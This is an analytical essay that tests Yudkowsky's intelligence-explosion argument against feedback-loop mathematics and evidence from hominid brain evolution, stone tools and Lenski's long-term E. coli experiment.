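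The fossil record could still be useful, because a determines how strong the feedback has to be. A blow-up needs b above 1/a, which is 1 if a is 1 and 10 if a is 0.1. If returns are logarithmic, no power of I is enough. Evidence that brains did not become exponentially harder to improve would therefore help Yudkowsky, by reducing the b that a blow-up needs. Getting that evidence from fossils requires some idea of how selection varied over time. For example, if ability rose steadily while cumulative effort grew as the square of time, a would be only 0.5.

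### What a change of units does

The scale we have used for ability so far is arbitrary. If we instead measure ability as J = I², the returns curve becomes J = C^(2a) and the supply of effort becomes J^(b/2). The first exponent doubles and the second halves, so their product is still ab. In general, replacing I with I^c multiplies a by c and divides b by c.

The next table describes a single process, with C = e^t, under four measures of ability.

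| Measure, J | Returns curve | Feedback curve | Ability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | J = C | J | e^t |
| I² | J = C² | √J | e^(2t) |
| √I | J = √C | J² | e^(t/2) |
| ln I | J = ln C | e^J | t |

The third row is the earlier example with a = 0.5 and b = 2, and the last row is the logarithmic example with steady gains. Both are the b = 1 loop with ability measured differently. A sceptic who says each step is exponentially harder and an enthusiast who says returns are linear could therefore be describing the same machine.

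Chess ratings show how the choice of scale can change the shape of a returns curve. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program roughly linear gains in Elo, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord points out. The ratio of two players' underlying strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If doubling the computing power added 60 points, it would multiply a program's strength by 1.41. Strength would then rise as the square root of computing power (a = 0.5), even though Elo would rise only logarithmically.

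Recent models of AI research deal with this by using only the combination of exponents that rescaling doesn't change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* states that the level of technology "has no natural units". In its model, technology raised to a power β grows in proportion to cumulative research, so a is 1/β. Better technology raises the supply of research with an exponent λη, where η is the gain in output from a given amount of computing and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The paper tests whether λη/β exceeds one, which is the same as the condition on ab. It adds a second ratio for the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the smaller ratio decides the outcome, because AI that gets much faster at only some tasks soon has to wait for people to do the rest.

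Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at the same threshold from another direction. He divides the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI by the rate at which further improvement gets harder. Small gains reproduce themselves when the ratio is above one and die away when it is below. Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale. With x = ln I, the power-law loop becomes:

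dx/dt = a × e^((b − 1/a)x)

Here b is the gain and 1/a is the rate of hardening, so his ratio is again ab.

Another solution is to measure ability by how fast a mind supplies design effort, so that a mind that supplies it twice as fast counts as twice as able. On this scale b is 1 by definition, so a alone decides the outcome, and linear returns fall exactly on the border between slowing down and blowing up. "Linear returns" would have to be measured on this scale to mean something for Yudkowsky's argument. Brain volume is a poor substitute, because we don't know how much more design work a 1,300 cm³ brain can do than a 900 cm³ one, and no hominid worked on designing brains.

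The value of the exponent a also depends on when one starts counting effort. Suppose ability tripled during the last 1% of all evolutionary effort on brains. The exponent is then about 109 if effort is counted from the first brains, but it could be below 1 if the count starts shortly before the tripling. Anyone estimating a from fossils faces this problem, because the hominid line occupies roughly the last 1% of the history of brains. This is one reason to ask only whether returns fell steeply within the hominid period, rather than try to estimate the exact exponent.

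Ord shows that if two measures always grow without limit together and one goes to infinity on some date, the other does so on the same date. But a change of units can alter whether growth counts as exponential, as the table shows. Some pairs of measures also don't grow without limit together. For example, the average time a system runs before making a mistake could go to infinity on some date, while the share of tasks it gets right would only reach 100%.

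### Does a folded-in curve have to flatline or blow up?

In 2008 Yudkowsky drew the bolder conclusion that a folded-in curve should either flatline or blow up, and that progress at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The 2013 paper calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough". Yudkowsky allows for some minds in between that improve themselves slowly and steadily, but he expects the range to be narrow and any mind in it to be moving towards the explosion.

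The flatline half of the claim has real examples. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it speeds itself up once, and running it again gives no further gain. EURISKO, a program that rewrote some of its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. In the model, a flatline occurs either because the stock of improvements is small, so the returns curve goes flat, or because G stays near zero until ability passes some threshold. Yudkowsky compares weak AIs to mice, which would do little better than chance at redesigning mice.

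He can give only loose bounds for the threshold. If anything can start an explosion, an AI as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann, but faster and running in parallel, should be able to, since people could not do better. His median guess for the threshold is between that AI and an improved compiler.

Power laws allow a wide range of growth between flatlining and blowing up. Exponential growth is fragile, because it requires ab to be exactly 1. At time 5, a loop with ab = 0.9 has accumulated 58 units of effort, one with ab = 1 has 148, and one with ab = 1.1 has 1,024 and will blow up at time 10. But the loop with ab = 0.9 also reaches 1,024, at time 10, and never flatlines. Loops with any ab between 0 and 1 keep growing, by a smaller percentage each year.

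Yudkowsky has a better argument if the claim is about human timescales. The equations leave the unit of time open. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the loop makes ability grow as the square of time. If the unit is a second, ability rises nearly two-billion-fold in a day. If the unit is a decade, it rises from 1 to 2.25 in ten years. People would call the first an explosion and the second slow progress, although the curve is the same. The unit could plausibly be anything from seconds to centuries, and only a small part of that range would produce change at a speed that people find natural. This is a reasonable argument, but it concerns a constant that folding in does not determine and that we cannot get from the hominid record.

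Growth can also accelerate for a while and then stop. In Burtsev's model, improvement gets harder as AI approaches the limit of the current research approach. If ability is x and the limit is 1, this hardening is 2/(1 − x) in his reference case. If the gain from feedback stays at 5, the ratio of gain to hardening starts at 2.5, falls to 1 at x = 0.6, and is 0.5 at x = 0.8. Improvements amplify each other until x reaches 0.6 and fade after that, unless a new approach moves the limit. Ord considers a similar path plausible, in which growth speeds up until the rounds of improvement cannot get any shorter, continues as a fast exponential, and then plateaus.

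Delay limits the speed in Burtsev's model too. If the ratio is 2 and an improvement takes six months to return in a better system, an extra gain can at most double every six months, however much research happens in the meantime. Burtsev also warns against inferring the ratio from the speed of progress. More money or more researchers can make AI improve quickly while the ratio stays below one, and a loop whose ratio has just passed one may look like ordinary progress for some time.

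### Logarithmic returns and negative feedback

Yudkowsky's fizzle series is the opposite case. A thousand units of work return an ability of only 6.908. The loop dies out almost immediately because each round adds about a thousandth of what the previous round added, so k is about 0.001.

The logarithm is only partly responsible, because the series also counts an ability of 6.908 as 6.908 units of work, which the mind contributes once. One early reader of the paper wondered what units this work was in, and the result depends heavily on the answer. If a mind of ability I supplied e^I units per round, an ability of 6.908 would supply another thousand units, as much as the original investment. And if the mind kept working, its ability would keep rising, though very slowly when G(I) = I. Yudkowsky gives the series as the case for a view he rejects, and that view depends on an assumption about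 feedback as much as his own does.

In 2008 Phil Goetz, a reader of Yudkowsky's blog, argued that work on any single problem brings logarithmic returns. Knowledge builds on itself, he said, only while it spreads into new fields. Anyone who keeps working on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, needs exponentially growing resources to keep up the pace. Goetz credited the point to the philosopher Nicholas Rescher and concluded that an AI studying how to improve itself would get only logarithmic returns. He also called the flatline-or-blow-up claim the most important and controversial part of Yudkowsky's argument. He found it convincing only if the whole process contained no negative feedback, which he thought unlikely.

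Yudkowsky thought history had nearly ruled out diminishing returns, and asked for an example of some other negative feedback. His own example was that governments and bureaucracies expand in good times and hold back economic growth. But he attributed this to human stupidity and conflicting incentives, which an AI would not share, and asked why an AI would not get rid of any such mechanism. Goetz replied that societies grow more complex until their members can no longer foresee the results of what they do, and that AIs might do the same. Another commenter pointed to hard limits, such as the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry information without error. Yudkowsky answered that a limit far above the human level would still allow everything he had predicted.

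Goetz was right that folding in does not produce the dichotomy without further assumptions. His own conclusion also needs a further assumption, because logarithmic returns can lead to creeping, steady or explosive progress depending on G. Yudkowsky's appeal to history, like the fossil evidence, at best constrains the returns curve, while Goetz's negative feedback could just as well act on the supply of effort. A more capable AI might have to wait for experiments, new chips, or checks on a design that has become too complicated to predict. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would remove such obstacles, but an AI that could do so would already have the strong feedback he was trying to establish.

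## Whether brain improvement got harder over time

If natural selection was a fixed optimizer, we can use the hominid record to ask whether equal amounts of design effort produced smaller and smaller gains in ability. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that there is little sign of this. He began with the spacing of three fossil species. He then argued that rival species should have caught up with humans if returns had fallen steeply, and that mutations with very small benefits could not have driven hominid evolution.

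### The spacing of the fossils

Yudkowsky compares the 3.2 million years up to *Homo erectus* with the 1.8 million years after it, but named fossils do not mark equal steps in intelligence.

Despite this objection, the intervals are evidence against a steep fall in returns over time, though at best weak evidence against a mild one. If improvement per million years had fallen tenfold from the first interval to the second, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* would have been only about one-eighteenth the size of the step before it, because the second interval was also shorter. That is hard to believe, even though nobody has a unit for measuring such steps and some of the difference between the two species was learned rather than inherited. A twofold fall is much harder to rule out, since the later step would then have been a little over a quarter the size of the earlier one.

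Yudkowsky's own reply is that throat shapes (which bear on speech), preserved tools, campfires and a chart of brain sizes all appear to show progress at a steady or somewhat accelerating rate. He admits that inferring better algorithms from bigger brains takes a long chain of reasoning.

A more serious problem is that all of these comparisons measure progress against time, while the returns curve measures it against effort. Yudkowsky thinks that selection pressure on brains rose. Suppose the two steps were equal in size. If the pressure stayed constant, each unit of effort produced about 1.8 times as much improvement in the second interval as in the first. If the pressure rose 1.8-fold, returns were constant, and if it rose 18-fold, they fell tenfold. The fossil dates would be the same in all three cases.

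The most extreme case Yudkowsky considers is a thousandfold rise in selection pressure on brains after *Homo erectus*, so that the last 1.8 million years held as much of this selection as all the time since many-celled life began. If the steps in ability were equal, returns would have fallen about 560-fold. Yudkowsky answers that the steps need not have been equal. He argues that anyone who believes in such enormous pressure should also find it plausible that humans are vastly smarter than chimpanzees, in which case a lot of selection produced a lot of ability. This is consistent, but it means that we can't infer the returns from the dates without independent measurements of both the pressure and the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees.

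Yudkowsky also makes the more modest point that rising selection pressure could explain why brain size seems to have grown faster over time, even if each improvement did not make the next one easier. Constant returns with rising pressure would produce the same acceleration. He is right, but falling returns with a larger rise in pressure would produce it too.

Human genes have changed a hundred times faster since the start of agriculture, according to a 2007 claim. If that is right, the last 10,000 years would hold as much genetic change as a million years at the old rate. Much of that change may have involved digesting milk and wheat, or skin colour at different latitudes. It also came far too late to explain how brains reached their modern size.

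### Why no other species caught up

Yudkowsky then argued that if returns had fallen steeply, humans should have close rivals. Suppose two species receive equal effort and one has a head start. If returns are falling, the leader gains less from each further unit of effort than the follower does, so the gap in ability shrinks. With constant returns the gap stays the same, and with rising returns it widens.

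Yudkowsky's example is language. He argues that if grammar was much harder to evolve than protolanguage (speech without grammar), chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage in the long time hominids needed to get from there to grammar. They did not, and one species came to dominate. He contrasts this with poison, which millions of species use without any of them getting far enough ahead to take over.

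The argument assumes that selection for the same abilities was equally strong in chimpanzees and hominids. Both have had the same number of years to evolve since the two lines split, but selection may not have favoured the same abilities in each. A slightly more talkative chimpanzee may have left no more offspring than its neighbours, especially as brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains* raises this possibility. One imaginary observer expects chimpanzees to learn to talk, since nearly all the selection that shaped hominid brains also shaped theirs. The other suggests several reasons why they might not, including that hominids had started down a steep slope in the genetic landscape that chimpanzees had not reached. If so, chimpanzees provide no information about returns further down that slope.

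Humans also had close rivals until recently. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, gives a brain volume of about 1,350–1,500 cm³ for both *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals, who died out around 40,000 years ago. By volume alone, Neanderthal brains matched those of *Homo sapiens*. The same review describes two late species with small brains, *Homo floresiensis* (about 430 cm³) and *Homo naledi* (465–610 cm³). *Homo floresiensis* lived on an Indonesian island between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago and made sophisticated tools. The present, with only one hominid species, is therefore not representative of the hominid period.

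Competition could produce a single winner whatever the returns to brain improvement were. A poisonous frog doesn't prevent a snake from being poisonous, but a hominid that hunts or fights slightly better than its neighbours can take their food and land. A small lead may be enough, so the leader could have eliminated its rivals even if its last improvements were hard to find. A commenter on *Surprised by Brains* added that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so innovations in early human brains could spread only as humans spread. The absence of talking chimpanzees is therefore weak evidence about the returns curve, because selection for other traits in chimpanzees would explain it just as well.

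### How small a benefit can be

Yudkowsky's other argument tries to set a lower bound on the returns to brain improvement without measuring selection pressure. In a population of N individuals, each with an average of U new beneficial mutations that each bring an advantage of s, fitness rises by 2NUs² per generation. If s falls to a tenth of its value, evolution slows down a hundredfold.

In the earlier example of 10,000 individuals, mutations with a 1% advantage raised fitness by 1% every 125,000 years. If each mutation gives only a 0.1% advantage, the same gain takes 12.5 million years, longer than the hominid line has existed. Each successful mutation also takes about 460,000 years to spread through the population, rather than 46,000. Once the advantage drops below roughly 0.005%, chance matters more than selection in a population of this size.

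Yudkowsky concludes that three things can't all be true: that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is small, that hominid brains went through a great deal of selection, and that the benefit of each mutation fell steeply. If the benefit had fallen steeply, hominids would not have evolved much, but they evolved quickly.

This sets a lower limit on fitness returns, the gain in surviving offspring. The case for an intelligence explosion needs a limit on cognitive returns, the gain in thinking ability. To separate the two, let g be the ability that a typical useful mutation adds, and let v be the selection pressure, meaning the fitness advantage that one unit of ability brings. Then s = vg, and:

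gain in ability per generation ≈ N × U × 2s × g = 2NUvg²

The table shows what happens if each mutation adds only a tenth as much ability as before. Each entry is a multiple of the original value.

| Selection pressure, v | Advantage per mutation, s | Gain in ability per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 times higher | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 times higher | 10 | 1 |

In the second row, mutations take hold as often as before, so Yudkowsky's floor holds even though the cognitive return on each mutation has fallen sharply. Ability improves more slowly, which a careful observer might notice. In the third row, ability improves at its original pace, and the record would show no sign of the fall in returns. The dependence on g² also holds when selection acts on variants that are already present, because its speed then depends on the variance among individuals, and variants with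 a tenth of the effect produce a hundredth of the variance.

Yudkowsky grants that diminishing cognitive returns could fit the evidence if small gains in ability led to disproportionately more offspring, as in runaway sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter. He says that the more this happened, the less of the benefit we should expect to carry over to a machine. But he calls the possibility "baroque", which is hard to reconcile with his own argument that selection pressure rose, since any rise makes a given gain in ability worth more offspring. A hundredfold rise is a lot to assume, though it is less than the thousandfold rise he was prepared to discuss.

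The floor rules out a simpler story, in which selection pressure stayed about the same while good mutations became steadily less useful. If that had happened, hominid brains would have stopped improving.

### Skulls

Since 2013 researchers have assembled much better series of brain volumes, estimated from the space inside fossil skulls. In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) used skulls from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago. They compared six descriptions of the trend, including a random walk, a long standstill and a standstill followed by growth. Gradual increase fitted best by a wide margin.

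They attributed 88% of the increase in brain size to growth within lineages if they recognized few species, and 64% if they recognized many. Most of the rest came from the arrival of larger-brained species of *Homo* and the disappearance of smaller-brained *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*, a related group with heavy jaws. That part of the increase reflects which species survived, so it does not directly measure how much selection improved any one lineage.

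Du and colleagues also worked out how fast brains would have grown under steady selection. They used a typical strength of selection from studies of other traits and species, and data on living people for how much brain size can respond to selection. At 27 years per generation, this predicts growth by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years. The fossils show slower growth in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Matching the average growth in the fossils would require halving the assumed strength of selection, to a level that field studies can't distinguish from zero. Du and colleagues think it more likely that selection came and went, with pauses too short to see in the fossils.

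Their explanation would make the pace of brain growth a poor measure of how hard improvements were to find. A population can respond to selection within a few generations and then stay near the best brain size for its circumstances. Over long periods, the pace of growth then depends on how fast the best size changes. If so, brains grew slowly because larger brains only gradually became worth having.

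Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls. Grouping them into steps of 100,000 years, he found four phases:

| Million years ago | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2–2.0 | Little net change |
| 2.0–1.5 | Growth |
| 1.5–0.7 | Little net change |
| 0.7–0.01 | Growth |

The boundaries between the phases are blurred, and the pattern depends on the length of the time steps. With steps of 50,000 years, Gingerich could no longer distinguish the growth phases from random change. With steps of 200,000 years, the growth remained but the standstills looked random. Fitting a single line to all the skulls makes the growth look steady throughout.

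Gingerich also inferred a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, close to the median that biologists measure in living species. The net change over the whole series was about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, more than a thousand times smaller. Measurement error and small samples inflate the first figure, but the contrast suggests that most short-term changes cancelled out. Selection may have changed hominid brains far more than the net growth shows, sometimes toward smaller brains.

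The largest of these studies, *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024), adds evidence of acceleration. It analysed 285 brain volumes along with body-size estimates, and repeated each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data because fossil dates, body sizes and family trees are all uncertain. After allowing for body size, it found that brains grew over time within species, and faster in later species. The correlation between a species' rate of growth and how recently it lived was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest of all. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) also favoured accelerating brain growth relative to body size.

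Püschel and colleagues take the differences between species as a sign that the strength of selection differed too. They reject the idea of constant, low-level selection pressure throughout the hominid period. The short version of the interval argument depends on something close to that idea to treat time as a measure of effort.

Experts disagree about the shape of the trend. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a 2023 review, emphasizes repeated standstills and casts doubt on the idea that processes within species drove the increase, while Püschel and colleagues conclude that they did. But none of these series shows growth fading as brains approached their modern size, so they don't support the view that hominid brains were nearing a ceiling. The closest thing to such a slowdown is a slight shrinkage since the end of the last ice age.

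Whether brain growth was constant or accelerating depends partly on whether it is expressed as a percentage or in cubic centimetres, and neither measures thinking ability. On Gingerich's single line, brains grew by about 52% every million years. Over the last three million years, that is a gain of roughly 210 cubic centimetres in the first million, 320 in the second and 480 in the third.

Selection may not have acted directly on brain size. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominid species. In the model, larger brains evolve because the genes that enlarge them also affect egg-producing follicles in the ovary, and selection acts on the follicles. This happens only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like accumulating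 culture. This is only one model, and other causes could produce the same sizes. If the model is right, the tripling of brain volume does not show how strongly selection acted on brain size itself.

### Stone tools

Stone tools are more direct evidence of thinking than skulls are. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, ranked 62 ways of making stone tools, from 57 sites, by the number of steps each required.

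| Period | Steps in the sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8–0.6 million years ago | up to 7 |
| After about 600,000 years ago | up to 18 |

The maximum rose by three steps in 1.2 million years, then by eleven in 600,000 years. If each step were an equal advance in intelligence, improvement would have become about seven times faster. But the highest count in a period also depends on how many sites survive from it, and fewer survive from older periods, so sampling may explain some of the acceleration.

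According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), Paige and Perreault instead attribute the late rise in tool complexity to cumulative culture, in which each generation learns and improves on what the last one knew. They compared the ancient tools with what toolmakers can achieve without building on earlier generations' discoveries. For this baseline they used tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, stones flaked by inexperienced people, and random flaking. On their account, the eighteen-step tools show what brains could do by drawing on a long tradition, and can't be used as a point on natural selection's returns curve because learning supplied some of the design effort.

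The early part of the series may have the same problem. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, the simple flaked stones that make up most of the early record. They found no gap long enough to suggest that hominids lost the skill and had to reinvent it. If the knowledge was passed down without a break, even simple tools may depend on learning as well as inherited ability.

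Newer dating lengthens the early period of little change in toolmaking. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) estimates statistically that Oldowan tools first appeared between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago, before the oldest known examples. Including the very early tools from Lomekwi in Kenya moves the estimated origin of deliberate flaking back to about 3.9 million years ago. Toolmaking would then have stayed at two to four steps for about two million years before becoming more complex. This makes a gradual slowdown look even less likely, but it also leaves very few changes to fit a curve to.

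### Bacteria whose effort can be counted

Researchers can draw a returns curve much more directly in the laboratory. In Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli*, twelve populations have evolved on the same food at the same temperature since 1988. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where it multiplies for about 6.6 generations until the sugar runs out. They freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can later thaw an ancestor, grow it in the same flask as its descendants, and measure fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates. Because conditions stay constant, the number of generations is a fair measure of effort, except in the few populations that evolved much higher mutation rates.

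Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness relative to the ancestor and t for generations, the curves are:

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095

In the first model, fitness can never exceed 1.70. The second is a power law, in which fitness rises more and more slowly but without limit. Both models fitted well, but the power law fitted better.

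*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested the two curves on new data. The data came from more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000.

| Generations | Observed gain | Power law predicted | Curve with ceiling predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
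| 50,000–60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000–60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The bacteria improved more than the power law predicted, and far more than the curve with a ceiling allowed. Extended to a million generations, the power law gives a fitness of about 2.25, which is not absurd for a bacterium. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed data from the experiment using two definitions of fitness. The long-term trend was the same under both, but the ranking of the twelve populations differed. Wiser (2015) found the same kind of power law in Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete.

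Returns still diminished steeply. On the fitted curve, fitness rose by 0.46 over the first 10,000 generations, but by less than 0.04 over the 10,000 after generation 40,000. Late in the experiment, doubling fitness would take about 1,500 times as many generations as had already passed. In the power-law model of a reinvestment loop, this corresponds to an exponent a of about 0.095. If intelligence had the same returns curve, the feedback exponent b would have to exceed 10.5 for growth to blow up.

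The benefit of individual mutations fell too. Couce, Limdi and colleagues disrupted every gene in bacteria from different stages of the experiment and measured how each disruption affected fitness (*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, 2024). The share of harmful mutations hardly changed over 50,000 generations, but the supply of strongly beneficial ones shrank sharply. Wiser and colleagues had assumed such a decline in their explanation of the power law, as had Baake, González Casanova and colleagues in *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (2018). A slowing fitness curve alone would not have established the decline, because several other mechanisms can produce the same shape.

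A population can keep evolving as the benefit of each mutation falls, but more slowly. Each flask of bacteria holds hundreds of millions of cells by the end of the day, and selection in a population that large can favour mutations with very small benefits. Hominid populations were thousands of times smaller, so a similar fall would have slowed their evolution more, which is a point in favour of Yudkowsky's floor.

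The comparison with brains is limited because the bacteria face the same task every day, whereas the climate, food and rivals of hominids kept changing and could make new improvements worthwhile. A gain in relative fitness also need not be a gain in another ability, such as producing more cells or reasoning better. *The stagnation paradox* (2021) points out that evolved bacteria grown on their own produce fewer cells than their ancestor does, although they win when the two compete.

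The experiment also shows how hard it is to detect diminishing returns over a short period. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, cumulative effort rose by 50%. Even with more than a thousand competitions, Lenski and colleagues could not detect the expected slowdown, and the average gain was slightly larger in the second half of that period. The hominid period is a much smaller share of the history of brains, about 1%. If brains had followed the bacteria's curve since they first evolved, with effort applied at a constant rate, progress would have slowed by less than 1% during the hominid period, too little for any collection of skulls to reveal. But ability would also have risen by only about 0.1%, and hominids clearly improved by far more. Either selection for intelligence had become much stronger or improvements had become easier to find, and the skulls and tools are compatible with both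 explanations.

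## What the growth of the brain shows

Yudkowsky also made an argument from brain size that doesn't depend on fossil dates or an estimate of selection pressure. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, energy that could otherwise go into fighting infection or raising young. If improvements in brain design had brought steeply diminishing returns, hominids should have ended up with smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Instead, their brains tripled in size, and Yudkowsky puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

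### Where a body spends its energy

Every organ runs on the same fuel, a molecule called ATP, so a body can use energy saved in one organ in any other. Suppose an extra unit of energy would lead to more surviving offspring if it went to the immune system than if it went to the brain. Mutations that shift energy from the brain to the immune system will then spread. Each further unit shifted helps the immune system less and harms the brain more, until the gain and the loss in offspring are about equal. Yudkowsky expects any species in rough evolutionary equilibrium to be close to that balance.

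Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that it does the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. The animal could think as well as before and use the saved energy elsewhere. But each unit of energy the brain uses now supports more thinking, which may make a larger brain worth having. Yudkowsky gives two everyday examples in which a saving does not lead to greater use of the same thing.

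If a room is already as bright as its owner wants, more efficient bulbs will cut the owner's spending on light, because extra brightness is worth nothing. In the same way, a hunter who can already outwit deer gains little from being cleverer, so a better brain design leads to a smaller brain.

The other example is a meal that needs one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns, or 54 in all. If buns took no work, nine meals would take 45 units, but a tenth would bring the total to 55, still more than the original 54. A brain might likewise have one part that scales badly and limits the rest. Improving another part would then save energy without allowing much more thinking.

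Since hominid brains grew, Yudkowsky concludes that they were in neither situation. He compares their history to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which using a resource more efficiently raises its total use. If lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may light so many more places that they spend more on it overall.

A simple model gives the condition for this. Let B be the size of the brain and q the quality of its design. The mental work it does is qB, so doubling the quality is as good as doubling the size. One more unit of mental work brings a benefit of v/(qB)^d, where v is the value of thinking in the animal's circumstances and d sets how steeply the benefit falls. With d = 1, doubling the amount of mental work halves the value of the next unit. If each unit of brain costs c, the best size is the one at which a little more brain just pays for itself:

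q × v/(qB)^d = c

B = (v × q^(1 − d)/c)^(1/d)

A better design makes a larger brain worthwhile when d is below 1, as in the Jevons paradox, and a smaller one worthwhile when d is above 1. When d is exactly 1, the total benefit rises as the logarithm of mental work, and brain size stays the same. So if only the design changed, the growth of hominid brains implies that d was below 1, meaning that returns fell less steeply than a logarithm's.

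### From brain to ability, and from ability to offspring

The exponent d combines two returns, the ability gained from a larger brain and the offspring gained from that ability. Extra ability no longer adds offspring in the light-bulb example, and a larger brain adds almost no ability in the hot-dog example. Yudkowsky takes the growth of hominid brains to show that both returns were significant, but one could have been very small if the other was large enough. Suppose ability rose only as the tenth root of brain size, so that doubling an animal's ability took a brain about a thousand times as large. If the benefit in offspring rose as the fifth power of ability, it would still rise as the square root of brain size. That gives d = 0.5, and brains would grow as their design improved.

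Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ in living people. A brain one standard deviation larger than average would then go with about 4.5 extra IQ points, and part of that difference may come from childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites. A brain 25% larger than average is within the normal human range, so that much extra size cannot be enough for superintelligence. John von Neumann apparently did not need a brain even twice the usual size. Yudkowsky also uses him as an example of ability that did not lead to more children, since he had only one.

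How much an ability helps an animal reproduce depends on its surroundings. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence is wasteful in a stable, predictable environment, because a large brain uses energy all the time. He also points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. How long a lineage survives has little bearing on Yudkowsky's argument, since selection favoured larger brains if their owners left more children than their neighbours did. The point about stable environments matters more, because it means the value of thinking can change while the design of the brain stays the same.

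Yudkowsky also uses brain size to argue against the idea that every further step in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power. Going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a brain a hundred times as large on top of better algorithms. This refutes anyone who claims that it must have. But the brain did grow fourfold, which is two doublings, and someone who holds the exponential view could count these as two steps in ability and credit the rest of the gap to better design.

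In *New report*, the post that announced the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky draws a narrower conclusion. He reads the brain's growth as evidence that the marginal fitness returns on brain size increased, "presumably due to improved brain wiring algorithms", and not as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size. This version of the argument is better, but the wiring explanation is still an assumption.

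### Larger brains without better design

In the model above, brains also grow if thinking becomes more valuable or energy becomes easier to obtain. The table shows how much v or q alone would have to change to triple brain size.

| Steepness of diminishing returns, d | Increase in the value of thinking, v | Increase in the quality of design, q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
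| 0.8 | 2.4-fold | 81-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold | no increase is enough |
| 2 | 9-fold | an increase shrinks the brain |

The last row is the steeply diminishing case that Yudkowsky wanted to exclude. Even in this case, brains would triple if thinking became nine times as valuable, if energy became one-ninth as valuable for other uses, or if both changed by smaller amounts. Harder foraging or cleverer rivals could make thinking more valuable, and richer food could make energy less valuable for other uses. *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes diet as apparently the main predictor of brain size in primates, and links the growth of human brains to the extra energy that cooking provided.

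If better design drove the growth, one might expect it to appear before the increase in size. The evidence is mixed. *What can volumes reveal about human brain evolution?* reports that tool use and other advances came before the major changes in brain size, and that researchers have suggested since the first *Australopithecus* find that brains were reorganized before they expanded. But a 2021 study of early *Homo* suggests that brains began to expand while their overall organization was still primitive. These studies rely on the impressions that brains leave inside skulls, which show the brain's surface but little of the wiring underneath.

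### A model of what drove the growth

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built a model in which the value of skill depends on the challenges an individual faces. Each simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain learns and stores skills, which she uses to get more energy. She faces four kinds of challenge: getting food alone, getting food with a partner, competing against another individual, and competing with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner took the energy costs of tissue mainly from published measurements, then searched for the mixture of challenges that would produce human-sized brains and bodies.

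The mix of challenges that best matched *Homo sapiens* was about 60% individuals alone against nature, 30% individuals cooperating against nature, 10% groups competing with each other, and almost no competition between individuals. This mix produced an adult brain of about 1.3 kg in a body of about 50 kg. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could rely on a partner's skill and spend less energy on their own.

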